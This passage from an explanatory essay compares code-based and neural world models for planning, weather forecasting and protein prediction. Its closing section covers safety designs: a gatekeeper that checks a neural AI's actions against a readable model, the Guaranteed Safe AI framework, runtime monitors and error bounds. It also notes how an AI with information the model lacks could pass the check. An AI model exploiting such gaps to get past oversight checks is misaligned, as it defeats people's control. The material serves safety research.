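- Does the block keep sliding after a push?
- Does contact move the block, or does the command move it directly?

The answers give eight possible forms, and the system keeps the one that predicts the most experiments correctly. It then fits the constants, such as the spring's strength, to recorded movements. The fit minimises the error over several consecutive steps, because a program can predict single steps well and still drift.

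On most tasks, the planner uses the cross-entropy method. It samples several hundred random action sequences, uses the program to predict where each one leads, keeps the best, samples new sequences near those, and repeats this for 10 or 15 rounds. It then carries out the first actions, observes the result and plans again.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduced the neural world model in this comparison, LeWM, which has 15 million weights. One part turns a camera image into 192 numbers, and another predicts the next 192 numbers from the current ones and the actions. Training rewards good predictions but also forces the numbers to spread out, because otherwise the network could give every image the same numbers, which would be easy to predict but useless. The planner searches for actions whose predicted numbers come closest to those for a picture of the goal. None of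 the numbers has a labelled meaning, although Maes and colleagues estimated the block's position from them quite accurately with a linear formula.

The table gives success rates in percent, over 50 starting positions per task for the programs:

| Method | Two-room | Reacher | PushT | Cube | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier code method | 98 | 18 | 0 | 66 | 45.5 |
| VisualPatchWorld, exact state | 96 | 72 | 22 | 86 | 69.0 |
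| VisualPatchWorld, state from images | 96 | 60 | 22 | 66 | 61.0 |
| LeWM, from images | 87 | 86 | 96 | 74 | 85.8 |
| Physics engine | 100 | 100 | 96 | 94 | 97.5 |

VisualPatchWorld's gain over earlier code methods comes mostly from choosing the right form for the program. On Reacher, two of the earlier methods produced programs that move the fingertip freely across the plane, as if no arm were attached. VisualPatchWorld's program updates the joint angles and calculates the fingertip's position from them.

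But part of VisualPatchWorld's 23.5-point lead over the best older method comes from advantages other than better learning. People gave it a short list of possible forms for each task, and it could run experiments, while the older methods had only recordings. The test also used incomplete versions of the older methods. For example, WorldCoder couldn't explore, and PoE-World ran without its own planner.

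The comparison with LeWM is even less equal:

| | VisualPatchWorld | LeWM |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Exact simulator state, plus experiments | Recorded images and actions |
| Prior knowledge | Possible forms of the dynamics for each task | Nothing specific to a task |
| Planner | Chosen separately for each task | Nearly the same for all tasks |
| Success on Reacher | Fingertip close to the target | Joints in the target position |

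Most of these differences favour the program. An arm with two joints can usually reach a point in two ways, so the fingertip test is easier to pass. The choice of planner matters even more. With the true physics engine, Reacher success was 16% when the planner committed to 25 steps at a time and 100% when it replanned after every step. On Cube, the planner chose from a library of recorded expert moves, and four of the six older code methods scored exactly 66%, so the library may account for much of the success.

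Even with these advantages, the program is well behind LeWM on average, and PushT accounts for the whole gap. Over the other three tasks, the program averages 84.7% when given the exact state, compared with 82.3% for LeWM. When the program gets its state from images, which is closer to LeWM's setup, its average falls to 74.0%.

A high success rate doesn't show that a program is right, either. VisualPatchWorld's analysis of Two-room describes a program that leaves out the walls, so the dot passes straight through where they should be. It still succeeds 96% of the time. Each goal is a point that the dot reached 25 steps later in a recording, and the recorded dot heads straight for the door and then straight for its target, so probably few of the tests require a detour. Someone reading the program would quickly notice that the walls are missing, which is an advantage over LeWM.

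### What code can express and what a system can learn

The last row of the first table shows the same planner using the hand-written physics engine instead of the learned program. The engine is also a program, so its score of 97.5% shows that code can express these dynamics well enough for planning. The 28.5-point gap between the engine and the learned program comes from a failure of learning, and PushT accounts for about two thirds of it.

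The engine has its own unfair advantage because it also runs the test world, so its score doesn't show that any program could predict a real block on a real table this well. The engine is also much longer than the learned programs, so it is readable only in the sense that a person could look up any particular line.

### Why contact is hard

Suppose a disc travels *p* millimetres towards a block whose edge is *e* millimetres away. If the block stops as soon as the push ends, it moves by

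max(0, *p* − *e*)

The formula is short but hard to fit. Suppose the true value of *e* is 10 millimetres, the program uses 13, and the disc travels 12. The block moves 2 millimetres, but the program predicts 0. Changing *e* to 12.9 or 13.1 still gives 0, so a method that follows the slope of the error can't determine which way to adjust *e*. The slope helps only when the program predicts that the disc touches the block. *ContactNets* (2020) describes the same problem for neural networks, which have to learn where and when contact begins.

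In two dimensions, the block also turns. Pushes slightly to the left and right of its centre turn it in opposite directions, so a tiny error in position can reverse the predicted rotation. Hard objects make this worse because the force rises steeply on contact. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, varied only the stiffness of the contact in a simple simulation. With greater stiffness, neural networks were harder to train, were less accurate on new cases and needed more data.

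Contact is also rare, so a program in which the block never moves is correct for most steps. Three of the older code methods produced such a program on PushT. In one episode with contact, the block's true movements added up to 140 pixels, but VisualPatchWorld's program predicted 16. The program models contact as soft springs, partly because stiffer contact can make planning harder even when it improves individual predictions.

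LeWM reaches 96% with the same physics. It learned from 20,000 expert episodes of about 196 steps each, or nearly four million steps. With 15 million weights, it can probably fit many kinds of contact separately, while the program has to cover them all with a few constants.

### Re-scoring the best plans

VisualPatchWorld also tested a compromise for PushT. In each round of the search, the program scored all 600 plans, and the physics engine then re-scored the best 180. Success rose from 22% to 96%, or to 88% when the state came from images. The program therefore usually placed good plans in its top 30%, but ranked the plans within that group poorly.

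This cuts the number of engine simulations per plan from 9,000 to 2,700. But anyone with an accurate engine could plan with it directly, so the program saves only computing time. A real robot would need another reliable way to check the shortlist. It's also unclear how much the program contributes, because the comparison doesn't include having the engine re-score a random 30% of the candidates.

### How planning with neural models fails

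Neural models have their own planning problem. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) carried out the planner's current plan after every round of search to test whether longer searches help. They used several published neural models, including LeWM and DINO-WM. DINO-WM predicts the features that an existing image network computes.

On Wall, a task about getting through a door, the success rate with DINO-WM rose to 56% after 11 rounds and then fell to 39% after 30, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. The final plans failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. With LeWM, this share was 47% on Reacher, 16% on Cube and 8% on PushT. Maes and colleagues had stopped after 10 rounds on every task except PushT, and stopping early may have prevented some of these failures with LeWM.

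The search favours plans that the model overrates, as it did with the cart that drove into a missing wall. Suppose 300 plans are equally good, but the model's estimate of each has a random error. On average, the plan that looks best is worse than it looks by about 2.9 standard deviations of that error. With 9,000 plans, the gap rises to about 3.8. A longer search also finds stranger plans. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that the search can lower the predicted cost while moving away from the actions in the training data, into regions where the model is least reliable.

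A reader can find the mistake in the cart's program, but Tian and colleagues found that the neural models' predictions were little help in telling the bad plans from the good ones.

One repair is to add a small network that estimates which actions would lead from one predicted state to the next. If these don't match the planned actions, the planner penalises the plan. This raised success from 39% to 76% on Wall, and from 70% to 81% on Cube with LeWM, where the planner could observe and replan. It added at most 3.1% to the planning time on any task.

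Some failures come from the search rather than from bad predictions, because the search never tries a good plan. To distinguish these from cases where the model ranked a bad plan first, *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu et al., 2026) had the model score a solution known to work. On PushT with DINO-WM, the model ranked the known solution above all the recorded candidates in 17 of 20 failures, so a better search would help. VisualPatchWorld's program, by contrast, ranks plans badly on PushT.

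On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the neural models also ranked plans badly. Jia and colleagues measured how well the planner's cost separated successes from failures, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 when they calculated it from what really happened, but 0.54 from the model's predictions. In one case, the model predicted an open door, but the real door stayed half shut. Averaging 30 similar recorded action sequences, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 tasks. Using the model to choose one of the same 30 solved at most 87.

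### Mixed designs

Systems that combine code with neural networks don't always rely on the code. In *ProDVI* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a rough Python program for how a simulated body moves. The program generates made-up transitions that are used to pretrain part of a value network, which estimates the future reward of an action. Ordinary reinforcement learning then corrects the network with real experience.

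On five movement tasks, this raised the average score by 38% after 250,000 steps, but by only 14% after a million. With a stronger learning method, the gains were 27% and 4%. The program is useful even if it is quite wrong, because real data can correct the network later. But the agent stops using the program once training starts, so you can't learn much about what the agent will do by reading it.

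The hybrid built by Chen and colleagues continues to use its code alongside the video model. For example, the code determines whether an attack hits based on the distance to the target and the weapon's range. It then produces a crude video of moving shapes for the video model to work from. If a player kills a city's ruler and leaves, the code can compute the consequences while the city is off screen. So far, Chen and colleagues have only judged a prototype by eye and have no measured results on control tasks.

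### Less data or better final performance

Programs usually need much less experience, while neural methods often eventually do better on tasks that involve contact or balance. The results in Pong fit this pattern, with PoE-World ahead of PPO early on and PPO ahead later.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model*, tested the extreme case in which the readable world model is perfect. They gave a GPT-6 Astra coding agent the source code of each environment and had it write a policy as a program, with no planner. In DoorKey, a small grid game, the agent reached an 80% success rate after 1,789 steps, while DreamerV3, a neural method that trains its policy inside a learned world model, needed 400,000.

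The advantage was much smaller for a simulated two-legged walker, where the program needed about 530,000 steps to reach the target score and PPO needed 633,000. DreamerV3 needed more than two million steps but ended up walking better than the program. When the agent worked only from recordings, its programs did far better than neural methods in mazes, but worse at running and at controlling a robot hand.

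Access to the source code explains only part of the saving. Without it, the agent still solved all four grid games every time, so most of what it needed there came from the language model's training, which may well have included these public games. The source code helped on eight of 16 tasks and made no difference or slightly hurt performance on the others. It helped most where good examples were scarce. In a simulated kitchen with few complete demonstrations, the agent scored 96 with the source code and 41 without it.

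The clearest measurement of the trade-off comes from a simulated running robot, for which Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of recorded data:

| Method | 1% of the data | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program by the coding agent | 41.0 | 42.5 | 42.7 |
| CQL, a neural method | 40.9 | 46.7 | 49.1 |
| TD3+BC, a neural method | 24.9 | 47.9 | 48.4 |

With ten recorded runs, the program did as well as the better neural method and far better than the other. With a thousand, it had hardly improved, and both neural methods had overtaken it. This is partly because the program imitated the recordings, which scored about 41, while the neural methods also used the recorded rewards to choose better actions than the recorded ones.

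## Comparing simulation codes with learned models in weather and protein science

Neural networks beat programs on several control tasks, but nobody had spent decades improving those programs. Scientists in weather forecasting and protein science have spent decades refining simulation codes based on the laws of physics. Learned emulators, which are neural networks trained on data or simulation output to do the job of a simulation code, have now overtaken those codes on many measures.

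### How a numerical weather model works

*Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) lists three stages in a traditional forecast: observations, data assimilation and a physics-based forecast. In the last stage, a program divides the atmosphere into cells, stores the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity of each, and uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate these quantities a short time later. It then repeats the step. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs such a program, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), with cells about 9 km wide and 137 layers.

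A toy version can follow the temperature along a single row of cells, with the wind blowing from left to right:

```python
def step(temps, wind, seconds, width):
    moved = wind * seconds / width
    upwind = [temps[0]] + temps[:-1]
    return [t - moved * (t - u) for t, u in zip(temps, upwind)]
```

`moved` is the fraction of a cell that the air crosses in one step. With 9 km cells, a wind of 10 metres per second and a step of 450 seconds, `moved` is one half. Three cells at 12, 20 and 20°C become 12, 16 and 20°C, because cold air has filled half of the middle cell. After another step the cold air should fill that cell completely, giving 12, 12 and 20°C, but the code returns 12, 14 and 18°C because it treats each cell as evenly mixed. Real weather models use better formulas, but they still only approximate the equations.

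Many clouds are smaller than a cell, so the program needs a rule of thumb for them, called a parametrisation. An old textbook rule estimates the cloudy share of a cell from its relative humidity *h*:

cloud cover = 1 − √((1 − *h*) / (1 − *c*))

The constant *c* is the humidity at which clouds begin to form. If *c* is 0.8, a cell with a humidity of 0.95 is half covered by cloud. The value of *c* doesn't follow from the laws of physics, so somebody has to choose it.

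Data assimilation finds the starting state. Suppose the previous forecast gives 15°C for a town, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there shows 17°C, with a typical error of 0.5. The best estimate *x* minimises

(*x* − 15)² / 1² + (*x* − 17)² / 0.5²

which gives 16.6°C. ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, does this for the whole atmosphere over a window of several hours. It looks for the starting state from which the program comes closest to all the observations in the window, without straying too far from the previous forecast. For a satellite, the program has to calculate what the instrument would have measured. This is a form of conditioning, as with the box whose pushes sometimes fail, but with around 60 million observations. The result is called an analysis.

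Small errors in the analysis grow quickly, so weather services also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. If it rains in 15 of 50 forecasts, the estimated chance of rain is 30%.

### How an emulator replaces the time step

ECMWF's learned system, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), starts from the same analysis as the IFS. Its network takes the present state and the state six hours earlier, and returns the state six hours ahead. Repeating this step 40 times, with each output fed back in as input, gives a ten-day forecast. According to ECMWF (2026), the network first learns to predict six hours ahead, then trains on sequences of up to 72 hours, where it must predict from inputs that contain its own earlier errors.

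The training data come mostly from ERA5, a reanalysis. ECMWF made it by applying one fixed version of its data assimilation to decades of old observations, which gives a consistent record of past weather on a grid. An emulator trained on this record can beat the physics code used to produce it, because the observations correct the code's forecasts. If the code always makes valleys a degree too cold after six hours, the observations pull the next analysis back towards the truth, and the network learns the corrected change instead of the code's error.

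A person can still read the emulator's inputs and outputs, which are quantities such as temperature and wind at a given height, unlike LeWM's 192 unlabelled numbers. Only the emulator's rule for getting from one state to the next is hidden in its weights.

### The forecasts so far

ECMWF began issuing AIFS forecasts operationally on 25 February 2025, and an ensemble version followed on 1 July. At the February launch, ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed physics-based models by up to 20% on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The energy figure covers only the forecast, and the physics code is still needed to produce the analysis and the training data.

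Later scores confirm the lead. The table combines results from *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) and *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues), which describes the version of AIFS that ECMWF introduced in May 2026.

| Forecast | AIFS compared with the IFS |
|---|---|
| Most variables, several days ahead | Errors typically 5–15% lower |
| Rain and snow | About 10% better, worth half a day to a day of extra warning |
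| Wave height | Errors about 10% lower |
| Position of tropical cyclones | Substantially more accurate |
| Strength of tropical cyclones | Less accurate, usually too weak |

ECMWF compares the overall gain to ten years of ordinary research and development. The newest addition, announced on 4 December in ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), makes experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead. It matches the skill of the IFS ensemble in weeks two to six, with smaller systematic errors.

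Average scores can favour vague forecasts, though. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal probability. A forecast that picks a town is perfect half the time and wrong by 20 mm in both towns the other half, so its mean squared error is 200. A forecast of 10 mm for each town has a mean squared error of 100, although that outcome never happens. ECMWF made the single-forecast version of AIFS less smooth in 2026 and accepted slightly worse scores, as Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*. An ensemble can avoid the problem by putting the storm over one town in half its forecasts and over the other in the rest.

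ECMWF still runs both its physics-based system, IFS, and its learned system, AIFS. It gives three reasons for keeping the physics-based system: all its forecasts depend on the 4D-Var analysis, only IFS provides every product at the resolution users need, and fully independent learned systems are as yet unproven in daily operation. AIFS works on a grid of about 30 km. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the finer IFS "remains indispensable" for detailed fields and for interactions between the atmosphere, ocean and land.

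### Record-breaking weather

The strongest evidence for keeping the physics code comes from forecasts of record-breaking weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2018 and 2020 when a place on land was hotter, colder or windier than at any time in that calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020. They compared the single high-resolution IFS forecast with three emulators (Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Fuxi).

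Across all the weather of 2020, the emulators were generally more accurate than the IFS, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, the IFS was more accurate at nearly every forecast length. Heat records made up only about one in 1,100 of the places and times tested, so they hardly affect an average score, just as the missing chess rule hardly affected average accuracy.

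The emulators' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones, as if each place had a soft limit near the most extreme value in the training data. As an exaggerated example, a model capped at an old record of 40°C would miss a day of 41°C by one degree and a day of 45°C by five. The equations in the IFS have no such limit, because they don't refer to past records.

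Testing only on days when a record was broken could favour a model that always predicts extremes. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on cases where the forecasts themselves exceeded the record, and the IFS still did better. The IFS also outperformed operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather when the team scored all three against the same reference data.

But Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University who was not part of the study, calls these emulators an "older generation" in Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. They make single forecasts and were trained to minimise average error, so some of the missing heat could come from the same smoothing that puts 10 mm of rain on both towns. Smoothing can't easily explain the whole gap, because the gap was widest for short forecasts, where the future is least uncertain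 and smoothing should matter least. The number of records also overstates the evidence, since one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells, and the study left out rain.

Nobody has yet published the same test for the AIFS ensemble. Gascón, Haiden and Vannière (2026), in *Forecasting extremes*, describe a comparison of AIFS with an experimental IFS that has 4.4 km cells, and call the emulators' skill on extremes an open question.

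### Wind at 9,246 stations

Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, tested the current kind of emulator, though on ordinary wind. They compared the two ECMWF ensembles with measurements taken at 9,246 weather stations between 13 September and 30 November 2025.

Their main measure is the continuous ranked probability score, which is lower, and so better, when an ensemble is close to the observation without being needlessly spread out. It is the average distance of the forecasts from the observation, minus half the average distance between two forecasts drawn at random. If an ensemble consists of 4 and 6 metres per second and the wind turns out to be 7, the average distance from the observation is 2. Two random draws, which can both pick the same forecast, differ by 1 on average, so the score is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

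The AIFS ensemble scored about 4% worse than the IFS at every forecast length up to 15 days. This contradicts ECMWF's own evaluations, in which AIFS is ahead on wind, especially over Europe and flat land. ECMWF's evaluations used different stations and periods from this one. The grid may also explain some of the difference, because the forecast for a station is the value at the nearest grid point, which can be much further away on a 30 km grid than on a 9 km one.

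At the stations, both raw forecasts scored worse than a baseline of the station's last 50 wind measurements. Forecasters normally correct such errors before using a forecast. Kocsis and Baran fitted a simple correction for each station to the previous 60 days, which adjusts the average and spread of the ensemble. For a station behind a hill, for example, the correction lowers the forecast wind speed. After correction, the IFS was significantly better than the emulator only for the first four days and on day 15. For users who correct their forecasts, the choice between the physics model and the emulator therefore makes little difference when forecasting ordinary wind.

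### When better physics makes the emulator worse

In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded the IFS, including its treatment of sea ice and the ocean. The new analysis was more accurate and the physics-based forecasts improved. But in a two-month trial before the upgrade, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026), in *Farewell to the external AI models*, found that three emulators, GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the existing AIFS, lost accuracy when they started from the new analysis. Two others, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, were unaffected. The three that lost accuracy had a final round of training on recent ECMWF analyses, so they had adapted to the characteristics of the old analysis. According to Clare and colleagues, AIFS errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%.

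ECMWF retrained AIFS with five months of trial data from the new system, which recovered most of the lost accuracy, but near-surface temperature errors over the Arctic remained up to 30% higher than before the upgrade. Chantry and colleagues scored each version against its own analysis, so part of the increase may come from the change in analysis. The increase was less apparent when forecasts were compared with real measurements.

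The emulator is therefore not independent of the physics code, which produces its training data and its starting point every day. ERA5 comes from a 2016 version of the IFS. Its successor, ERA6, is in production, with the first data due towards the end of 2027, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026). Emulators also provide little check on one another. Zhang and colleagues found that they tended to make mistakes on the same records, possibly because they share training data.

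### Forecasting directly from observations

ECMWF is also trying to remove this dependence. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues) describes GraphDOP, a network that learned only from past observations, without any reanalysis. It takes 12 hours of measurements from satellites, weather stations and other instruments, and predicts what they will measure next. It can also predict what a thermometer would read at a place that has none.

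In June 2022, GraphDOP's short-range temperature forecasts for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics had a typical error of 1.8 degrees, compared with 2.4 for the IFS. Its temperature forecasts stayed more accurate than the IFS's for about four days, and its surface wind forecasts for ten. Higher in the atmosphere, the IFS was more accurate after a day or so. GraphDOP's errors were higher in winter. Boucher and colleagues compared the two at the same resolution, which removes the advantage of the IFS's finer grid. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) reports that a newer version of GraphDOP now runs in real time as a prototype and can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest observations.

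If this approach succeeds, emulators will no longer need a physics code, but they will also lose its readable state. AIFS receives a state in which physicists have named every number, whereas GraphDOP builds its own, with 1,024 unlabelled numbers at each point of its internal grid. People can still request a temperature or a wind speed, but the network fundamentally predicts instrument readings, like the network in the diamond vault. It may not distinguish a drifting sensor from a warming ocean unless readings from other instruments differ between the two cases.

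### How readable were the weather codes?

People may lose less than they expect when they switch from a simulation code to an emulator, because the code can be too long to read in practice. A global weather model can have hundreds of thousands of lines. At ten seconds a line, half a million lines would take about 1,400 hours to read, and the reader would still have to run the model to get tomorrow's forecast.

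The constants are hard to interpret too. The developers of the IFS cannot observe many of its constants directly, so they adjust them to improve the forecasts (Arduini, Raoult and colleagues, *Improving forecast model parameters with data assimilation increments*). Climate modellers do the same to match quantities such as the global balance of radiation (Bonnet, Pastori and colleagues, 2025, *Tuning the ICON-A 2.6.4 climate model*). Adjusting constants by hand can become "a maze of subjective choices" (*Simultaneous optimization of 20 key parameters*). *Bayesian optimisation of parameters in the ECMWF IFS* presents a newer tool that partly automates the work by searching for values that lower the forecast error.

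Such tuning can change what a constant means. In the cloud rule, lowering *c* from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the cloud cover at 95% humidity from 50% to 59%. If the rest of the program lets in too much sunlight, the lower value may improve the forecasts even though clouds begin to form at 80% humidity. In the code, *c* is still labelled as the humidity at which clouds form, but its value now also compensates for the error in sunlight, so the label would mislead a reader, as with a `diamond_location` that tracks the camera picture.

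Being able to read a simulation code still helps developers repair it. Forecasters knew that the IFS left heavy showers in one place for too long, so its developers revised the rules for rising air and clouds. ECMWF (2026) expects the new rules to move rain inland from the sea more realistically. Nobody can look up the rule for showers in an emulator. Developers can add simple limits, such as no negative rainfall, and *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) found that physical constraints substantially improved AIFS's rain forecasts. To fix most other faults, developers have to change the training.

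Knowledge of physics also helps people test a network they can't read. The first AIFS had air rising and sinking too strongly near the top of the atmosphere. Clare and colleagues found that the new version corrects this and forms the large tropical circulation properly. The correction didn't lead directly to better scores, so someone who looked only at the scores would have missed it.

Researchers can also use a physics code to simulate worlds that never existed, for example by doubling the carbon dioxide or flattening a mountain range. The published list of AIFS inputs does not include carbon dioxide, and although the height of the land is an input, the network was trained only on the Earth's real mountains. These limits hardly matter for the daily forecast, but they matter a great deal for climate research.

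### NeuralGCM and other hybrids

Google's NeuralGCM, which Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues presented in 2024, keeps the equations for the large-scale movement of air and replaces the rules of thumb with a neural network. In simplified form, each step is:

```python
def step(state, seconds):
    change = fluid_equations(state) + network(state)
    return state + seconds * change
```

The whole program is differentiable, so a computer can work out how a small change to any weight would alter the forecast days later. The network can therefore train while connected to the equations and learn rules that work well with them. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study of records, adds that differentiability also helps to find good starting states.

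NeuralGCM's ensemble was about as accurate as ECMWF's for forecasts of up to 15 days. A person can read its fluid equations and measure how much the neural network adds to them in any grid cell. But the network can correct mistakes in the equations as well as represent clouds, and, as with a tuned constant, a reader can't tell from the output how much of it is correction. Kochkov and colleagues also found that NeuralGCM doesn't extrapolate to climates very different from today's, even though part of its physics is written as readable equations.

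### Folding proteins with physics

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The folded shape usually has the lowest free energy, so a program can predict it by calculating the forces between the atoms and letting them move. This method, called molecular dynamics, has a readable transition function, like a weather model. Each step adds up terms for stretched bonds, electric charges and atoms that come too close, then moves every atom slightly.

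Simulating protein folding is difficult because it takes so many steps. A typical step covers two femtoseconds, or two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating one millisecond takes 500 billion steps, and many proteins need longer than that to fold. In 2011, D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate the folding of 12 small proteins. This was a success for the physics, but the method was not practical for millions of larger proteins.

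Small errors in the energy are another obstacle. A folded protein is often only 5 to 15 kilocalories per mole more stable than an unfolded one, and this small difference is left after thousands of much larger terms nearly cancel out. If 1,000 terms each had an independent error of 0.2 kilocalories per mole, the total would typically be off by about 6, enough to favour the wrong shape. Practical programs such as Rosetta therefore took shortcuts. Rosetta built candidate shapes from fragments of known proteins and scored them with a mixture of physics and statistics, so even the approach called physics-based had long relied on data.

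DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 overtook these methods in 2020 at CASP14, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. It had learned from the roughly 170,000 structures laboratories had worked out by then, and from related proteins in other species. Related proteins help partly because two positions in the chain that tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded shape.

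AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape directly from its chain, without simulating folding. It is therefore not a world model of the atoms, and it can't be run forward to show what happens when the protein warms up. Researchers still use molecular dynamics to study how proteins move. Emulators are catching up here too, with help from physics simulations. Microsoft's BioEmu, from 2025, predicts the range of shapes a protein takes on and was trained partly on over 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics.

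### Proteins with the binding site removed

Newer networks also predict where a drug or other small molecule attaches to a protein. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether four of them, including AlphaFold 3, had learned the physics of this binding. They altered the pocket where a protein binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. In one version they replaced every amino acid that touches ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the attraction. In another they used phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that fills the pocket.

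Both changes would have affected the output of a program that calculated forces. The networks still tended to put ATP in the old pocket, sometimes with its atoms overlapping the protein's. They were probably reproducing the position ATP had in many similar proteins in their training data. The test is limited because its expected answers came from chemical reasoning, and a real protein with so many changes might not even fold. But two atoms can't occupy the same space in any protein, so the overlaps are clear errors.

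This resembles the emulators' problem with record heat. In both cases the networks did very well on inputs like their training data, but their predictions changed too little when an input went beyond it.

### How far the two cases generalise

Weather and protein science both suited neural networks unusually well. Each field had an enormous, carefully checked collection of data, a question that stayed the same for decades and an agreed way to score the answers. The physics codes and laboratories that the networks overtook had produced much of that data. A robot in an unfamiliar building has none of this, so the two cases are weak evidence that a neural world model would also do best there.

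Weather and protein science are better evidence about the limits of code. Scientists in both fields knew the basic laws, but a program that applied them exactly was too slow to run, and one fast enough to use needed rules of thumb. A game in ARC-AGI-3 doesn't have this problem, because its exact rules are short and run in an instant. Simulating a block pushed across a table is closer to simulating the weather, since a program fast enough to use also needs rules of thumb.

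The risk from a model's errors also depends on how people use its predictions. A forecast doesn't change the weather, and nobody searches through thousands of possible actions for the one with the best predicted weather. Drug designers search through thousands of molecules for the one a model predicts will bind best, which makes them more likely to pick a molecule the model is wrong about. A planner inside an AI system searches in the same way, so an emulator's rare errors are more dangerous there than its record in weather forecasting would suggest.

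## Using a readable world model in a safety argument

A safety argument is a case that an AI system is unlikely enough to cause serious harm. It has to cover errors in the system's world model as well as the system's plans, because planners tend to pick actions whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly. How accurate a readable model has to be depends on how the system uses it.

### Planning inside the model or checking against it

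In one design, the AI plans only inside the readable model. If the planner is an ordinary search procedure, its choices depend only on the program, the goal and the output of the perception front end. People can read the program and the goal. But the program has to be good enough for the planner to find useful plans, and VisualPatchWorld's program for pushing a block usually wasn't.

In the other design, a neural AI proposes actions, and a gatekeeper runs each one in the readable model and blocks those that might cause harm. Nobody has to understand the neural AI, and the model can be much cruder. Suppose the box on the grid is heavy and a worker is four cells away. The gatekeeper's whole model could be that a push moves the box at most one cell, in some direction. This model can't be used to plan a route, but it is enough to prove that three pushes can't bring the box to the worker. The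 model also stays true if a push fails or the box sticks.

The problem for the gatekeeper is that the neural AI may have information about the world that the model lacks. If the room has a ramp that isn't in the model, a push that sends the box rolling down the ramp will pass the check.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave such designs a common framework with three parts:

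- The **world model** takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set allows for things nobody can put a probability on, such as what a person will do.
- The **safety specification** gives a policy a number between 0 and 1 in a given world model, for example the probability that the box never reaches the worker.
- The **verifier** calculates this number or proves a bound on it, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

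Checking a formal proof is much easier than finding one. A few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking, so people don't have to trust the AI that found the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide. Black-box simulators are at level 1, and causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3. Programs written by a language model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main challenges for such programs.

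The specification is also difficult to write, because nobody has a precise general definition of harm. One option is to write it in logic but let neural networks recognise the concepts in it. This brings back the problem of variables that don't mean what their names suggest.

### How an error in the model enters the bound

Suppose the verifier proves that a plan of *n* steps is safe in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the plan is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If the plan still has a probability δ of causing harm in the model, the bound becomes

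probability of harm ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − ε)^*n*

The table sets δ to one in a million. The last column gives the number of independent, error-free test steps needed to justify 95% confidence in the value of ε. This number is about 3/ε.

| Model error per step, ε | Bound for 10 steps | Bound for 1,000 steps | Error-free test steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 300,000 |
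| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 3 billion |

In the middle row, the bound for 1,000 steps is ten thousand times the risk that the proof allows, so a better proof would hardly lower it, but a better model or a shorter plan would. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting a system act for a limited time and then verifying it again. But a hundred ten-step plans carry about the same total risk as one 1,000-step plan unless somebody uses the pauses to catch errors. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also recommend a runtime monitor, which compares predictions with observations and hands control to a trusted backup system when the two disagree. The monitor helps only if the first error does no serious damage.

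The bound is pessimistic because it treats every error as harmful. But it holds only if ε covers every state the plan might reach. An average over ordinary states isn't enough, as the chess-like game showed.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

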